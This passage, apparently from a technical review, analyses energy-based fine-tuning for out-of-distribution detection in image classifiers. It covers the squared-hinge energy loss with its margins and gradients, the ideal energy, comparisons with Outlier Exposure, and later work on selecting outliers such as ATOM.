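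The other two papers of 2018 also compared their losses with an extra class. In the CIFAR-100 ensemble of Vyas and colleagues, the extra class gave an FPR95 of 84.09% on iSUN, compared with 22.95% for the entropy margin, and classification accuracy dropped to 54.18%. That setting is unusually unfavourable to an extra class, since every CIFAR-100 class is a known class for four networks and "none of the above" for the fifth. In the digit experiments of Dhamija and colleagues, the extra class was much better than plain softmax but worse than both of their losses. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it did better than their Entropic Open-Set loss at every threshold they report.

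Dhamija and colleagues attribute the weakness to the extra class, which requires the network to place all outliers, however different, in one region of its feature space. An unseen kind of outlier may fall outside that region, among the known classes. With a uniform target, an outlier can share features with a known class as long as its feature vector is short.

In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on ImageNet, dividing its classes into known classes, outliers used in training and outliers used only in testing. Training with the uniform target improved almost all of the detection scores they applied afterwards. But most of the methods worked well on the outlier classes used in training and poorly on the unseen ones, especially unseen classes that resembled the known ones.

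## Two squared hinges on the energy score, 2020

The 2018 penalties set a margin either on a difference between in-distribution (ID) data and outliers or on the ID data alone. Liu and colleagues set a separate margin for each group on the energy score, E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)). They call the procedure energy fine-tuning because it continues training an already trained classifier.

### The loss and the examples it penalises

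The loss has three parts:

L = mean over ID examples of [−log p(y | x)]
  + λ · mean over ID examples of max(0, E(x) − m_in)²
  + λ · mean over auxiliary outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))²

The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy, the only part that uses class labels. The second part penalises ID examples with energies above m_in, and the third penalises outliers with energies below m_out. Each penalty is the squared distance to the margin and is zero once the example reaches it. Because ID energies should be low, m_in has to be lower than m_out.

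For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues chose m_in = −23, m_out = −5 and λ = 0.1. These margins give the following penalties before multiplication by λ.

| Energy | Penalty for an ID example | Penalty for an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| −25 | 0 | 400 |
| −23 | 0 | 324 |
| −14 | 81 | 81 |
| −5 | 324 | 0 |
| −2.3 | 428 | 0 |

In this loss, m_in is an upper bound for ID energies and m_out is a lower bound for outlier energies. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which applies the two penalties to energies computed from hidden layers, describes the margins this way. Liu and colleagues describe the loss more loosely, as penalising samples whose energy lies between m_in and m_out. It also penalises ID examples above m_out and outliers below m_in, and does so more heavily because they are further from their margins.

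After fine-tuning, the detector works as it did before, with a threshold that accepts a chosen share of ID inputs, such as 95%. This threshold is separate from the two margins and may fall anywhere, depending on the ID energies after fine-tuning.

If the margins were swapped, energies between −23 and −5 would incur neither penalty, so the loss would not force the groups apart. Equal margins don't create a gap either. The detection library pytorch-ood sets both margins to −1 by default (*Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.energy*). An ID example at −1.01 and an outlier at −0.99 then incur no penalty, so users who want a gap must set the margins themselves.

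The same code has a second peculiarity in its branch for segmentation, where a network classifies every pixel. For outlier pixels, it subtracts the logits from m_out and then computes an energy from the result, instead of subtracting the energy from m_out. With m_out = −5, a pixel with one logit of 10 and nine of zero should incur a penalty of about 25, and a pixel with ten logits of zero should incur none. The code gives them nearly equal penalties of 7.9 and 7.3.

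### How the penalties move the logits

The derivative of the energy with respect to a logit is minus the softmax probability of that class:

∂E/∂fᵢ = −exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) = −p(i | x)

The chain rule then gives the gradients of the two squared hinges for examples that have not reached their margins:

- for an ID example above m_in: −2(E(x) − m_in) · p(i | x)
- for an outlier below m_out: 2(m_out − E(x)) · p(i | x)

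Gradient descent raises the logits of ID examples and lowers those of outliers, and the logit of the most probable class changes most. The change is proportional to the distance between the example's energy and the margin, so it shrinks smoothly as the energy approaches the margin.

For an outlier with a confident prediction, the penalty mostly lowers the top logit, which brings the class probabilities closer together. Energy fine-tuning therefore tends to make the classifier less confident on outliers, as Outlier Exposure (OE) does. But the energy penalty can reach zero at any level of confidence, whereas the OE loss reaches its minimum only when all the probabilities are equal.

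### The freedom that classification leaves open

The hinges control the overall level of an input's logits, which cross-entropy does not constrain. Adding a constant c to every logit lowers the input's energy by c but changes neither its probabilities nor its cross-entropy. The gradient of the cross-entropy for logit i is p(i | x), minus 1 if i is the correct class. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so a gradient step taken directly on the logits does not change their average. The gradients of an active energy penalty sum to −2(E(x) − m_in) or 2(m_out − E(x)), so a step on them does change the average.

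Two outliers for a ten-class network illustrate how this differs from OE, which depends only on the probabilities.

| Logits of the outlier | Top probability | OE loss (minimum 2.30) | Energy | Squared hinge with m_out = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 4, nine of −6 | 0.9996 | 9.00 | −4.00 | 0 |
| Ten of 10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | −12.30 | 53.3 |

The first outlier satisfies the energy margin even though its prediction is nearly certain. The second has a uniform prediction, the best possible result under OE, but its energy is far too low. A detector should therefore use the score that training acted on, which is energy after energy fine-tuning and a probability-based score after OE.

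Before Liu and colleagues, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) used this freedom in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* to turn a classifier into a model of how probable an input is, with density p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z. Computing Z, the constant that makes the density integrate to one, would require an integral over every possible image. Their method, JEM, therefore generates images from the model during training, lowers the energy of real images and raises that of the generated ones. Energy fine-tuning needs neither Z nor generated images, because it raises the energy of real outliers instead. It is also much quicker. Grathwohl and colleagues report about 36 hours of training on one graphics processor, compared with about six minutes for Liu and colleagues, who start from a finished classifier.

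### A worked example

Before fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 photograph and the SVHN house number that Liu and colleagues compare have energies of −11.19 and −7.11. SVHN is one of their test sets, but the house number can stand in for an auxiliary outlier here. With margins of −23 and −5 and λ = 0.1, the penalties are:

| | CIFAR-10 photograph | SVHN house number |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | −11.19 | −7.11 |
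| Distance to its margin | 11.81 | 2.11 |
| Squared hinge | 139.5 | 4.45 |
| After multiplication by λ | 13.95 | 0.445 |
| Size of the push on the energy | 2.36 | 0.42 |

The photograph already has lower energy than the house number, as intended, but their energies differ by only 4.08, while the margins are 18 apart. Most of the penalty comes from the photograph, whose energy has to drop by 11.81, more than doubling in magnitude, to reach its margin. The house number's energy is only about two units short of its margin. If the classifier's confidence of 1.0 is in the correct class, the photograph's cross-entropy is close to zero, and nearly all of its training signal comes from the energy penalty.

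An outlier can satisfy its margin of −5 without any training if the network's logits are near zero. If a ten-class network produces ten logits of zero, the energy is −log 10, or −2.30. This is above −5, so an outlier incurs no penalty. An ID example with the same logits incurs a penalty of 428, because its margin is −23, and reaching that requires at least one very large logit. With 100 classes and all logits at zero, the energy is −4.61, which is still above the outlier margin.

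The penalty and the cross-entropy can also conflict. Suppose the classifier assigns the photograph to the wrong class with near certainty, at the same energy of −11.19. The cross-entropy pushes the wrong logit down and the correct one up, each with a strength of 1. The energy penalty pushes each logit up in proportion to its class's probability, so nearly all of its push of 2.36 goes to the wrong class. The wrong logit therefore rises by 1.36 units for every 1.00 the correct one rises, and the classifier becomes more confident in its mistake.

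With λ = 0.1, this happens to a confidently misclassified ID example whenever its energy is more than 10 above m_in. The calculation assumes that an example's logits can change independently of other examples, whereas a real network changes them through weights that all inputs share. Such examples are also rare in the training data of a finished classifier, and the conflict fades as their energy falls. It evidently did little overall harm on CIFAR-10, where Liu and colleagues found a slightly lower test error after fine-tuning. Still, the freedom in the logits makes the two goals compatible only at the end of training, and they can interfere with each other before then.

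### What an ideal network would learn

Suppose a network could give every input any energy and any class probabilities. Let p(x) be the density of ID data at x and q(x) the density of the auxiliary outliers, and suppose that both are positive and that m_in < m_out. The expected energy penalty at x is then

p(x) · max(0, E − m_in)² + q(x) · max(0, m_out − E)²

Below m_in, only the outlier term is active, and raising the energy reduces it. Above m_out, only the ID term is active, and lowering the energy reduces it. The minimum must therefore lie between the margins, where the derivative is zero:

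2p(x)(E − m_in) − 2q(x)(m_out − E) = 0

Solving for E gives the ideal energy:

E*(x) = m_in + (m_out − m_in) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This elementary calculation does not appear in the 2020 paper, but Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) proved the result in an equivalent form in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They also showed that the cross-entropy does not affect it, because once a network has the best class probabilities, adding a suitable constant to all of an input's logits produces the ideal energy without changing those probabilities. The weight λ therefore makes no difference in the ideal case.

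With margins of −23 and −5, an input that is equally common in the ID data and the outliers has an ideal energy of −14. If it is nine times as common in the ID data, its ideal energy is −21.2, and if it is nine times as common in the outliers, its ideal energy is −6.8. Different margins would shift and stretch these values but keep their order, so an ideal network always ranks inputs by the ratio of the two densities.

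Liu and colleagues motivate the energy score by its link to the density of the inputs, but after fine-tuning, the ideal energy ranks inputs by the ratio of their ID density to their outlier density. Suppose input A has an ID density of 0.01 and an outlier density of 0.001, and input B has 0.1 for both. A is ten times rarer than B among ID data, but its ideal energy is −21.4, compared with −14 for B, so A is scored as more in-distribution. This ranking matches a ranking by ID density only if the outlier density q(x) is the same everywhere, which means the outliers are uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network to tell CIFAR-10 from such noise. It detected the noise perfectly, but its AUROC averaged 45.9% on seven other test sets, slightly worse than guessing.

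The ideal OE classifier ranks inputs differently again. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, its probability for class y is a mixture of the true class probability and 1/K, weighted by how likely the input is to be ID. In a ten-class problem, suppose one image is 90% likely to be ID but could equally well show either of two classes, while another is only 60% likely to be ID but clearly shows one class. Their top probabilities after OE are 0.46 and 0.64, so the second image is ranked as more likely to be ID. The energy score ranks the first as more likely, at −21.2 against −15.8, because it depends only on how likely each image is to be ID. If the test outliers came from the same source as the auxiliary ones, the energy ranking would be the best possible. For other outliers, the class information in OE may help.

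The formula does not apply where either density is zero. If only ID data occur at x, any energy of m_in or lower minimises the loss, and if only outliers occur, any energy of m_out or higher does. Where neither occurs, the loss does not constrain the energy. An unseen kind of outlier may well lie in such a region, and its energy then depends on how the network generalises.

Two other methods have the same ideal ranking as energy fine-tuning. One adds a class for outliers to the classifier and scores each input by the probability of that class. The other trains a network to classify images and separately predict whether they are ID. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared all three on CIFAR-10, with auxiliary outliers from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. The table gives FPR95 in percent, with ID inputs as the positive class.

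| Method | OpenImages | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Average of seven unseen sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy fine-tuning | 1.44 | 10.39 | 65.60 | 18.59 |
| Extra class | 0.05 | 2.36 | 72.00 | 18.83 |
| Separate ID prediction | 0.04 | 4.65 | 77.50 | 19.56 |

All three models separate CIFAR-10 almost perfectly from the source of their auxiliary outliers, as the theory suggests. Their averages across unseen sources are within one point of each other, but their results on individual sources differ by up to 12 points. All three accept most CIFAR-100 images as in-distribution. Some of the differences between the models may come from training, since the energy model was a finished classifier trained with outliers for ten more epochs, while the other two were trained with outliers throughout.

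### Why the hinges are squared

Without the squares, the expected penalty between the margins would be p(x)(E − m_in) + q(x)(m_out − E). This is linear in E with slope p(x) − q(x), so its minimum is always at one end. An ideal network would give the energy m_in to every input more common among ID data and m_out to every input more common among outliers. An input with a 51% chance of being ID would get the same energy as one with a 99% chance. The squares make the ideal energy vary gradually with the density ratio.

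The hinges contribute less to this result. *On the Effectiveness of Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) analyses a network trained without hinges, using the squared distance between its scores and two fixed targets, one for real images and one for generated images. Its ideal score is an average of the two targets weighted by the densities of real and generated images, the same formula as for E*. Hinges matter for examples beyond their margin. A plain squared distance from −23 would penalise an ID example at −30 and push its energy back up, while the squared hinge adds no penalty.

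Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, give a related argument about gradients. They study classifiers trained to score positive examples above negative ones, using losses that depend on the difference between the two scores. They compare how strongly five standard losses push on a pair:

- The plain hinge pushes equally hard on all pairs that fall short of the margin, however bad the error.
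- The logistic loss levels off for the worst errors.
- The exponential loss can concentrate almost entirely on the worst errors.
- The plain square keeps pushing on pairs that are already far enough apart.
- The squared hinge pushes in proportion to the error and stops at the margin.

Chen and colleagues argue that training with the plain hinge can stall when many pairs are badly misranked. If every pair in a batch falls short of the margin, the hinge's gradient depends only on the average over positives and the average over negatives, which may point in an unhelpful direction. The squared hinge gives more weight to the worst errors within each group. Their experiments on eight image tasks and eight text tasks support this account. The gradients in energy fine-tuning have the same form, but they act on single examples with fixed margins, a setting Chen and colleagues did not study.

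Pushing hardest on the worst errors also has a drawback when the data contain mistakes. If a picture of a dog is included by mistake among the auxiliary outliers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, its energy may be around −23, which gives a penalty of 324, four times that of an outlier at −14. With a plain hinge, its penalty would be only twice as large as the other outlier's.

### One margin or two

Liu and colleagues also tried a single hinge on the difference between the two energies:

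max(0, E(x_in) − E(x_out) + m)

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" reports that, with a single hinge on the difference in energy between an in-distribution input and an outlier, the difference could become stable while the energies themselves did not. This can happen because adding the same constant to all the logits of both inputs changes neither the hinge nor the cross-entropy, so the loss does not hold the energies at any particular level. The paper found that training with two separate hinge terms was more stable and more flexible.

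All four reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published Liu and colleagues' paper, supported its acceptance, but one called the two margins redundant and pointed out that Hendrycks and colleagues had already used a margin loss for PixelCNN++. Liu and colleagues replied that with a single margin the energies drifted from batch to batch, which lowered classification accuracy by 0.57 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 points on CIFAR-100. The reviewer raised the paper's score but was "still not convinced" that two margins were necessary, while accepting that a consistent benefit to accuracy would be a reason to keep them.

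The evidence on accuracy is weak. The paper's main models come from one fine-tuning run each, and if the same is true of this comparison, chance could explain part of the half-point difference. The drift can harm accuracy only indirectly, through the weight changes that produce it, because shifting all of an image's logits by the same amount cannot change its predicted class.

The reviewer's objection is partly right. Most classifiers add a bias to each logit in the last layer, and adding 10 to every bias lowers every energy by 10. So for any network trained with margins of −23 and −5, another network has the same probabilities, the same ranking and the same loss with margins of −33 and −15. Ignoring any penalty on the size of the weights, the lowest achievable loss depends only on the gap of 18 between the margins. Training has to hold the energies at some level, but the exact level is largely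 a convention. The chosen level does matter because fine-tuning is short and starts from a network whose energies are already at a particular level.

Another of Liu and colleagues' reviewers pointed out that energy tracks the logarithm of a density only up to a constant that depends on the network. Fine-tuning changes the network, so energies from before and after are hard to compare. The reviewer suspected that the squared terms were there for this reason, to keep the energies bounded. That is only partly true, because each term bounds its group on one side. An ID energy of −1,000 or an outlier energy of 1,000 would incur no penalty. The energies stay between the margins only where ID data and outliers overlap. The one-sided bounds come from the fixed margins, so plain hinges would also provide them.

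The same reviewer suggested replacing the logits with the logarithms of the softmax probabilities, which would fix the level of the scores for every network. This cannot work with the energy score, because every input would have an energy of 0. The exponentials of those logarithms are the probabilities, which add up to one, and −log 1 = 0.

Later work confirms the drift and stops it without a second margin. *Decoupled Graph Energy-based Model for Node Out-of-Distribution Detection on Heterophilic Graphs* (2025) trains an energy model to give real data lower energies than generated data. When the loss contained only the difference between the two groups' average energies, that difference held steady while the energies themselves fluctuated to numerically unstable values. Adding the average squared energy of both groups to the loss fixed this by pulling all energies towards zero.

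He, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?*, use a similar remedy in a detector for unfamiliar molecules. A small network assigns each molecule a score s, which should be higher for outliers, and training minimises

−log σ(β · [s(x_out) − s(x_in)]) + λ · [s(x_in)² + s(x_out)²]

averaged over pairs, where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The first term has no margin and depends only on the difference, and the second keeps the scores near zero. He and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising the first term ranks inputs by their probability of being ID. Energy fine-tuning has the same ideal ranking, so in theory the choice between one difference and two margins affects only how training gets there.

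Their remedy also needs tuning. On one dataset, detection of molecules with unfamiliar core structures was best at λ = 0.05 and fell sharply at higher values, while detection of molecules of unfamiliar sizes stayed nearly perfect up to λ = 1. He and colleagues report large improvements over other detectors, including the energy score, but those detectors were not trained on outliers. Their scoring network is also separate from any classifier, so drift in its scores could not affect classification accuracy. Preventing such an effect was the only practical reason for two margins that the sceptical reviewer would accept.

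## First results and the choice of margins and weights

Liu and colleagues trained with their energy loss under the same conditions as Outlier Exposure (OE), so the two methods can be compared directly. They fine-tuned a trained WideResNet classifier for ten epochs, using 80 Million Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. Each step used 128 in-distribution (ID) images and 256 outliers. The learning rate started at 0.001 with cosine decay, and λ was 0.1. Since CIFAR has 50,000 training images, ten epochs take about 3,900 steps and use about a million outliers.

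### Uneven gains over Outlier Exposure

Average FPR95 fell from 8.53% with OE to 3.32% with energy fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, and from 58.10% to 47.55% on CIFAR-100. With SVHN as the ID data, it fell from 4.03% to 2.45%. The table gives the CIFAR results from Liu and colleagues, along with those for a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance that uses no outlier training. That detector measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of the nearest class, relative to how widely the features vary. All figures are FPR95 in percent, with ID inputs as the positive class.

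| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-100, OE | CIFAR-100, energy | CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 4.36 | 1.04 | 65.91 | 28.97 | 57.52 |
| Places365 | 19.07 | 9.00 | 57.92 | 51.23 | 88.83 |
| LSUN-Crop | 2.89 | 1.67 | 21.92 | 16.04 | 91.18 |
| iSUN | 6.32 | 1.60 | 72.39 | 67.23 | 26.10 |
| LSUN-Resize | 5.59 | 1.25 | 69.36 | 64.83 | 21.23 |
| Textures | 12.94 | 5.34 | 61.11 | 57.01 | 39.39 |
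| Average | 8.53 | 3.32 | 58.10 | 47.55 | 54.04 |

More than half of the improvement in the CIFAR-100 average comes from one test set, SVHN, where FPR95 fell by 37 points. On the other five sets the improvement averages 5.3 points, and the detector still accepts about two thirds of the images from LSUN-Resize and iSUN.

The Mahalanobis detector did far better on those two sets, probably because it reacts to traces of resizing, such as the artificial noise known to affect LSUN-Resize, rather than to the unfamiliar scenes. LSUN-Crop and LSUN-Resize show the same kinds of scene, yet the detector accepted 91.18% of the cropped images and only 21.23% of the shrunk ones. Resizing does not explain its lead on Textures.

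None of the six test sets closely resembles the CIFAR classes. In a separate comparison with generative models, Liu and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100, a near-OOD set, and fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.87 to 0.94. This result may overstate the method's performance, because the auxiliary outliers may still have included other pictures of the CIFAR-100 subjects.

The comparison with OE also changes both the loss and the score. Liu and colleagues scored the OE classifier by its maximum softmax probability and their own by its energy, so part of the gain could come from the score rather than the loss. Hendrycks and colleagues had already improved some OE results by changing only the score.

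Each classifier comes from one fine-tuning run with a fixed random seed. The published figures are averages over ten random batches of test images, which reduces random variation from the choice of test images but not from training. One reviewer asked Liu and colleagues why they gave no standard deviations and whether they had tried any network besides WideResNet. Choi, Chung and Jeong later addressed both points in *Optimizing Three Critical Factors for Practical and Effective OOD Detection Fine-tuning* (2023), using a ResNet-18 and eight random seeds. Energy fine-tuning again outperformed OE, with an average AUROC of 96.81% against 95.41% on CIFAR-10 and 86.07% against 81.96% on CIFAR-100, so its advantage is not due to chance in one run or to the choice of one network.

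Fine-tuning barely changed classification in the 2020 experiments. Test error on CIFAR-10 fell from 5.16% to 4.87% (4.98% in the paper's text), while OE raised it to 5.32%. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning raised test error from 24.04% to 24.58%. These changes amount to 29 and 54 images out of 10,000, too few to interpret from a single run.

### Finding the margins

Liu and colleagues suggest looking for m_in near the finished classifier's mean energy on ID data, and for m_out near its mean energy on outliers. Some later tests use median energies instead. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned with different pairs of margins and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95 on validation outliers. These were the noise and damaged ID images that Hendrycks and colleagues had used to tune OE, so Liu and colleagues did not use the test outliers to choose the margins. Another reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues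 praised this as sounder than the practice in several published papers.

The search covered four values for one margin and three for the other. Each run takes about six minutes, so all 12 combinations take a little over an hour on one graphics processor.

The main text of the paper swaps the two ranges, listing −3, −5 and −7 for m_in and −15, −19, −23 and −27 for m_out. The appendix gives the values that Liu and colleagues selected, which were m_in = −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, with m_out = −5 for both. The error matters to anyone working from the main text, because swapped margins do not force the two groups apart.

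The margin selected for CIFAR-100, −27, is the lowest in the search range, so an even lower one might have done better on the validation outliers. The usual remedy is to extend the range until the results get worse. The selected margins also show that the mean energies are only a starting point. The CIFAR-10 photograph in the worked example had an energy of −11.19 before fine-tuning, less than half as far from zero as the margin of −23, though this is only one image.

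This way of choosing margins and weights still has two weaknesses. The settings with the lowest FPR95 on noise and scrambled pictures may not have the lowest FPR95 on photographs of unfamiliar things. FPR95 also doesn't measure classification accuracy, so a user would have to check that separately on held-out ID data.

### An in-distribution margin that is too low

Liu and colleagues also plotted FPR95 against m_in, from −10 down to −1,000, with a separate curve for m_out at −3, −5 and −7. They found that m_out made little difference within this range. A very low m_in, however, could make training difficult and detection worse. (They call such a margin "too small", meaning too negative.)

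The gradient of the squared hinge may explain this. The table shows the effect of different values of m_in, with λ = 0.1, on the CIFAR-10 photograph, whose energy starts at −11.19.

| m_in | Distance to the margin | Penalty after multiplication by λ | Push on the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −23 | 11.81 | 13.95 | 2.36 |
| −100 | 88.81 | 789 | 17.8 |
| −1,000 | 988.81 | 97,775 | 198 |

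The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to any single logit is at most 1 in magnitude. The energy penalty's gradient is of similar size at m_in = −23, but about 200 times larger at m_in = −1,000. The network then mostly learns to raise whichever logit is already largest, even if that class is wrong. Outliers pass through the same weights as ID images, so their logits tend to rise too, which makes the margin m_out harder to satisfy.

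A high m_in causes a milder problem. With m_in at −10, the photograph already satisfies its margin, so its ID term is zero, and the two margins are only five units apart.

### Why margins do not carry over between networks

Margins are fixed energy values, but the scale of the energies differs between classifiers. If every logit of a network doubles, its predicted classes and accuracy stay the same, but its energies change a great deal. The photograph would move from −11.19 to about −22.4 and the SVHN house number from −7.11 to about −14.2. With margins of −23 and −5, the squared hinges would change as follows.

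| | Photograph | House number |
|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 139.5 | 4.45 |
| Doubled logits | 0.4 | 85 |

Doubling the logits moves nearly all of the penalty from the ID image to the outlier. Training with the same pair of margins can therefore change two classifiers in quite different ways, even if they make identical predictions. Training length, the penalty on large weights and network design can all affect the size of the logits.

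The choice of margins also depends on the number of classes, K. If all K logits equal a, the energy is −a − log K. An outlier with equal logits therefore reaches m_out = −5 only if each logit is at most 2.70 in a ten-class network, 0.39 with 100 classes and −1.91 with 1,000. The loss thus penalizes an ImageNet classifier that gives an outlier a logit of zero for every class, but not a CIFAR-10 classifier that does the same. Keeping the same requirement on the logits when going from ten classes to 1,000 means lowering m_out by log 100, or 4.6. The ID margin needs much less adjustment, because one large logit determines the energy of a confidently classified image almost regardless of the number of classes.

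The biases in the last layer can correct a constant difference in level, but no shift can correct a difference in scale, which changes the gap between ID data and outliers.

Energy fine-tuning can improve detection even when the margins are badly matched to the network's energies. Choi and colleagues reused the WideResNet margins unchanged on their ResNet-18 and for a "long-tailed" version of CIFAR-10, in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. On the long-tailed data, the classifier's mean energy before fine-tuning was −8.71 on ID images and −6.05 on Textures, so the average ID image was more than 14 units from its margin and the average texture only about one. Energy fine-tuning raised average AUROC over six test sets from 80.33% to 91.86%. Choi and colleagues do not report a search for better margins on this network, so the effect of the mismatch on AUROC is unknown.

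### The penalty weight and the batches

Liu and colleagues describe a search for the margins but not for λ, which they set to 0.1. This value is not comparable with the λ of 0.5 in OE, because OE's λ multiplies a cross-entropy of a few units, whereas theirs multiplies a squared distance in energy that can reach the hundreds.

A suitable λ also depends on the network's initial weights. When Choi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier from random weights with the energy loss, λ = 0.1 reduced its accuracy to 50%. Lowering λ to 0.01 gave 65.92%, still far below the 75.70% of ordinary training. The starting energies probably explain this. A new network with 100 logits near zero gives every image an energy of about −4.6, which is 22 units above a margin of −27. At λ = 0.1, the energy loss then has a gradient of 4.5 with respect to the energy, several times larger than the cross-entropy gradient,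 before the network has learned to tell any classes apart. At λ = 0.01, the energy loss's gradient is 0.45.

The original loss averages the ID penalty and the outlier penalty separately, so the two groups count equally even with 256 outliers and 128 ID images. The classification version in pytorch-ood instead averages over the whole batch of 384. Compared with the original, this divides the loss by three and then doubles the outlier penalty relative to the other two parts. Its default weight is 1.0, ten times the value Liu and colleagues used. Repeating the 2020 experiments with this library requires changing the default weight and both default margins, and either using equal numbers of ID images and outliers or reweighting the two groups.

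### Accuracy against detection

Fine-tuning with outliers usually lowers classification accuracy somewhat, and a larger penalty weight lowers it more. Choi and colleagues studied this trade-off between accuracy and detection mainly with OE, and proposed three changes to improve it. They used only 30,000 auxiliary outliers from a published collection of 300,000 random web images, because using more made little difference to detection.

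Their most effective change is self-distillation. A frozen copy of the original classifier supplies target probabilities for the ID images, softened by a temperature of 4, and the classifier being trained has to keep its predictions close to them. The table gives accuracy and average AUROC on CIFAR-100, in percent, for OE with different weights. The original classifier has an accuracy of 75.7% and an AUROC of 79.78%.

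| λ for OE | Accuracy, OE alone | AUROC, OE alone | Accuracy, with distillation | AUROC, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.86 | 81.96 | 75.55 | 80.16 |
| 1 | – | – | 75.43 | 81.99 |
| 5 | 72.20 | 82.88 | 74.20 | 84.56 |
| 10 | – | – | 73.10 | 84.58 |

At λ = 0.5, distillation protects accuracy but loses most of the improvement in detection. Its benefit appears at higher weights. At λ = 1, detection is as good as with OE alone at λ = 0.5, and accuracy is 1.6 points higher. Beyond λ = 5, accuracy keeps falling and detection no longer improves.

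Choi and colleagues trace the loss of accuracy to OE's effect on ID images. The training is meant to flatten the logits of outliers, but it also flattened those of ID images. On the long-tailed CIFAR-10, OE changed the mean energy of ID images from −8.71 to −3.36 and that of Textures from −6.05 to −2.34. The effect was largest for rare classes. The negative energy summed over all test images assigned to the two most common classes was about three times the sum for the two rarest before fine-tuning, 11 times after OE, and about five times with distillation. Accuracy fell from 73.28% to 69.73% with OE and rose to 74.79% with distillation and a higher λ.

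Their second change is to select which outliers to train on. They rank the outliers by the original classifier's top probability and take a band near the confident end, such as the 75th to the 85th percentile for CIFAR-10. Outliers with higher top probabilities improve detection, but those with the highest often look like actual ID images, and training on them harms both accuracy and detection. The last change adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes them away from those of other classes and outliers.

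The next table compares these changes with energy fine-tuning on ResNet-18. Figures are percentages, and each is an average over eight runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, energy score | 93.69 | 91.55 | 75.70 | 79.78 |
| OE | 93.12 | 95.41 | 73.86 | 81.96 |
| OE with all three changes | 93.38 | 96.70 | 73.13 | 85.59 |
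| Energy fine-tuning | 93.33 | 96.81 | 74.50 | 86.07 |
| Energy fine-tuning with the changes | 93.64 | 96.99 | 74.93 | 86.38 |
| Energy loss from random weights | 90.50 | 95.85 | 65.92 | 81.54 |

On CIFAR-100, combining the three changes lowers the accuracy of OE by 0.7 points, although Choi and colleagues present the combination as improving both detection and accuracy. On CIFAR-10, energy fine-tuning without the changes does about as well as OE with all three, and on CIFAR-100 it does better on both measures. Adding the changes to energy fine-tuning improves either measure by at most half a point.

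Their diagnosis of OE suggests that this is because the energy loss already contains a term that keeps the energies of ID images low, which prevents much of the flattening that distillation is meant to repair. On the long-tailed CIFAR-10, energy fine-tuning alone raised accuracy from 73.28% to 74.77%, whereas OE lowered it. Distillation at full strength even made detection worse when combined with the energy loss, and Choi and colleagues reduced its weight to a tenth for the ordinary CIFAR datasets.

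The small gains from the additions also deserve some caution. Choi and colleagues chose the band of outliers that gave the best detection, and they did not apply this selection to energy fine-tuning where it lowered results on their main test sets. The test results therefore influenced the settings, which the validation outliers used in 2020 were meant to prevent.

Energy fine-tuning lowered accuracy in these experiments too, by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, somewhat more than the single runs of Liu and colleagues had suggested. Training from random weights lowered it by three points and nearly ten, respectively. For OE on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues had instead found that training from scratch gave better accuracy and detection than fine-tuning. They used a different network and a much larger pool of outliers, so the advantage of fine-tuning may depend on the setting.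 Fine-tuning has at least one clear advantage with the energy loss, because a trained classifier already produces large logits for familiar images and so starts much closer to m_in.

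## Which outliers to train on, 2020 to 2026

Liu and colleagues drew their auxiliary outliers at random from a large pool. As training goes on, more of these outliers pass the margin m_out and stop affecting the network. If 240 of the 256 outliers in a batch have passed it, the outlier penalty acts only on the other 16. From 2020 on, several groups therefore looked for better outliers, by selecting them from the pool or by making artificial ones. The FPR95 figures in this work treat ID inputs as the positive class.

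### Hard outliers and near-duplicates

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, trained on outliers that were hard for the current model to recognise. Their classifier has an extra class for outliers instead of squared hinges, and the probability of that class is the detection score. Before each epoch, the method draws 400,000 candidates, sorts them from hardest (lowest outlier probability) to easiest, and trains on a block of 100,000. A setting q determines how many of the hardest candidates the block skips, which is none at q = 0 and 50,000 at q = 0.125.

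Chen and colleagues call this method NTOM. ATOM adds adversarial training, which makes small changes to the pixels of some outliers so that the model mistakes them for ID images. To measure the effect of selection, they also trained a model with ATOM's loss on random outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Selection lowered average FPR95 from 51.50% to 32.30% on CIFAR-100 and from 2.65% to 1.69% on CIFAR-10. When an attacker altered the CIFAR-10 test outliers, selection lowered FPR95 from 44.31% to 20.55%. NTOM, which lacks adversarial training, accepted 99.90% of the altered outliers.

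The hardest outliers were not always the best, as ATOM's FPR95 on unaltered test outliers shows:

| q | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hardest) | 0.07 | 2.24 | 44.38 |
| 0.125 | 1.30 | 1.69 | 26.91 |
| 0.25 | 1.36 | 2.34 | 32.43 |
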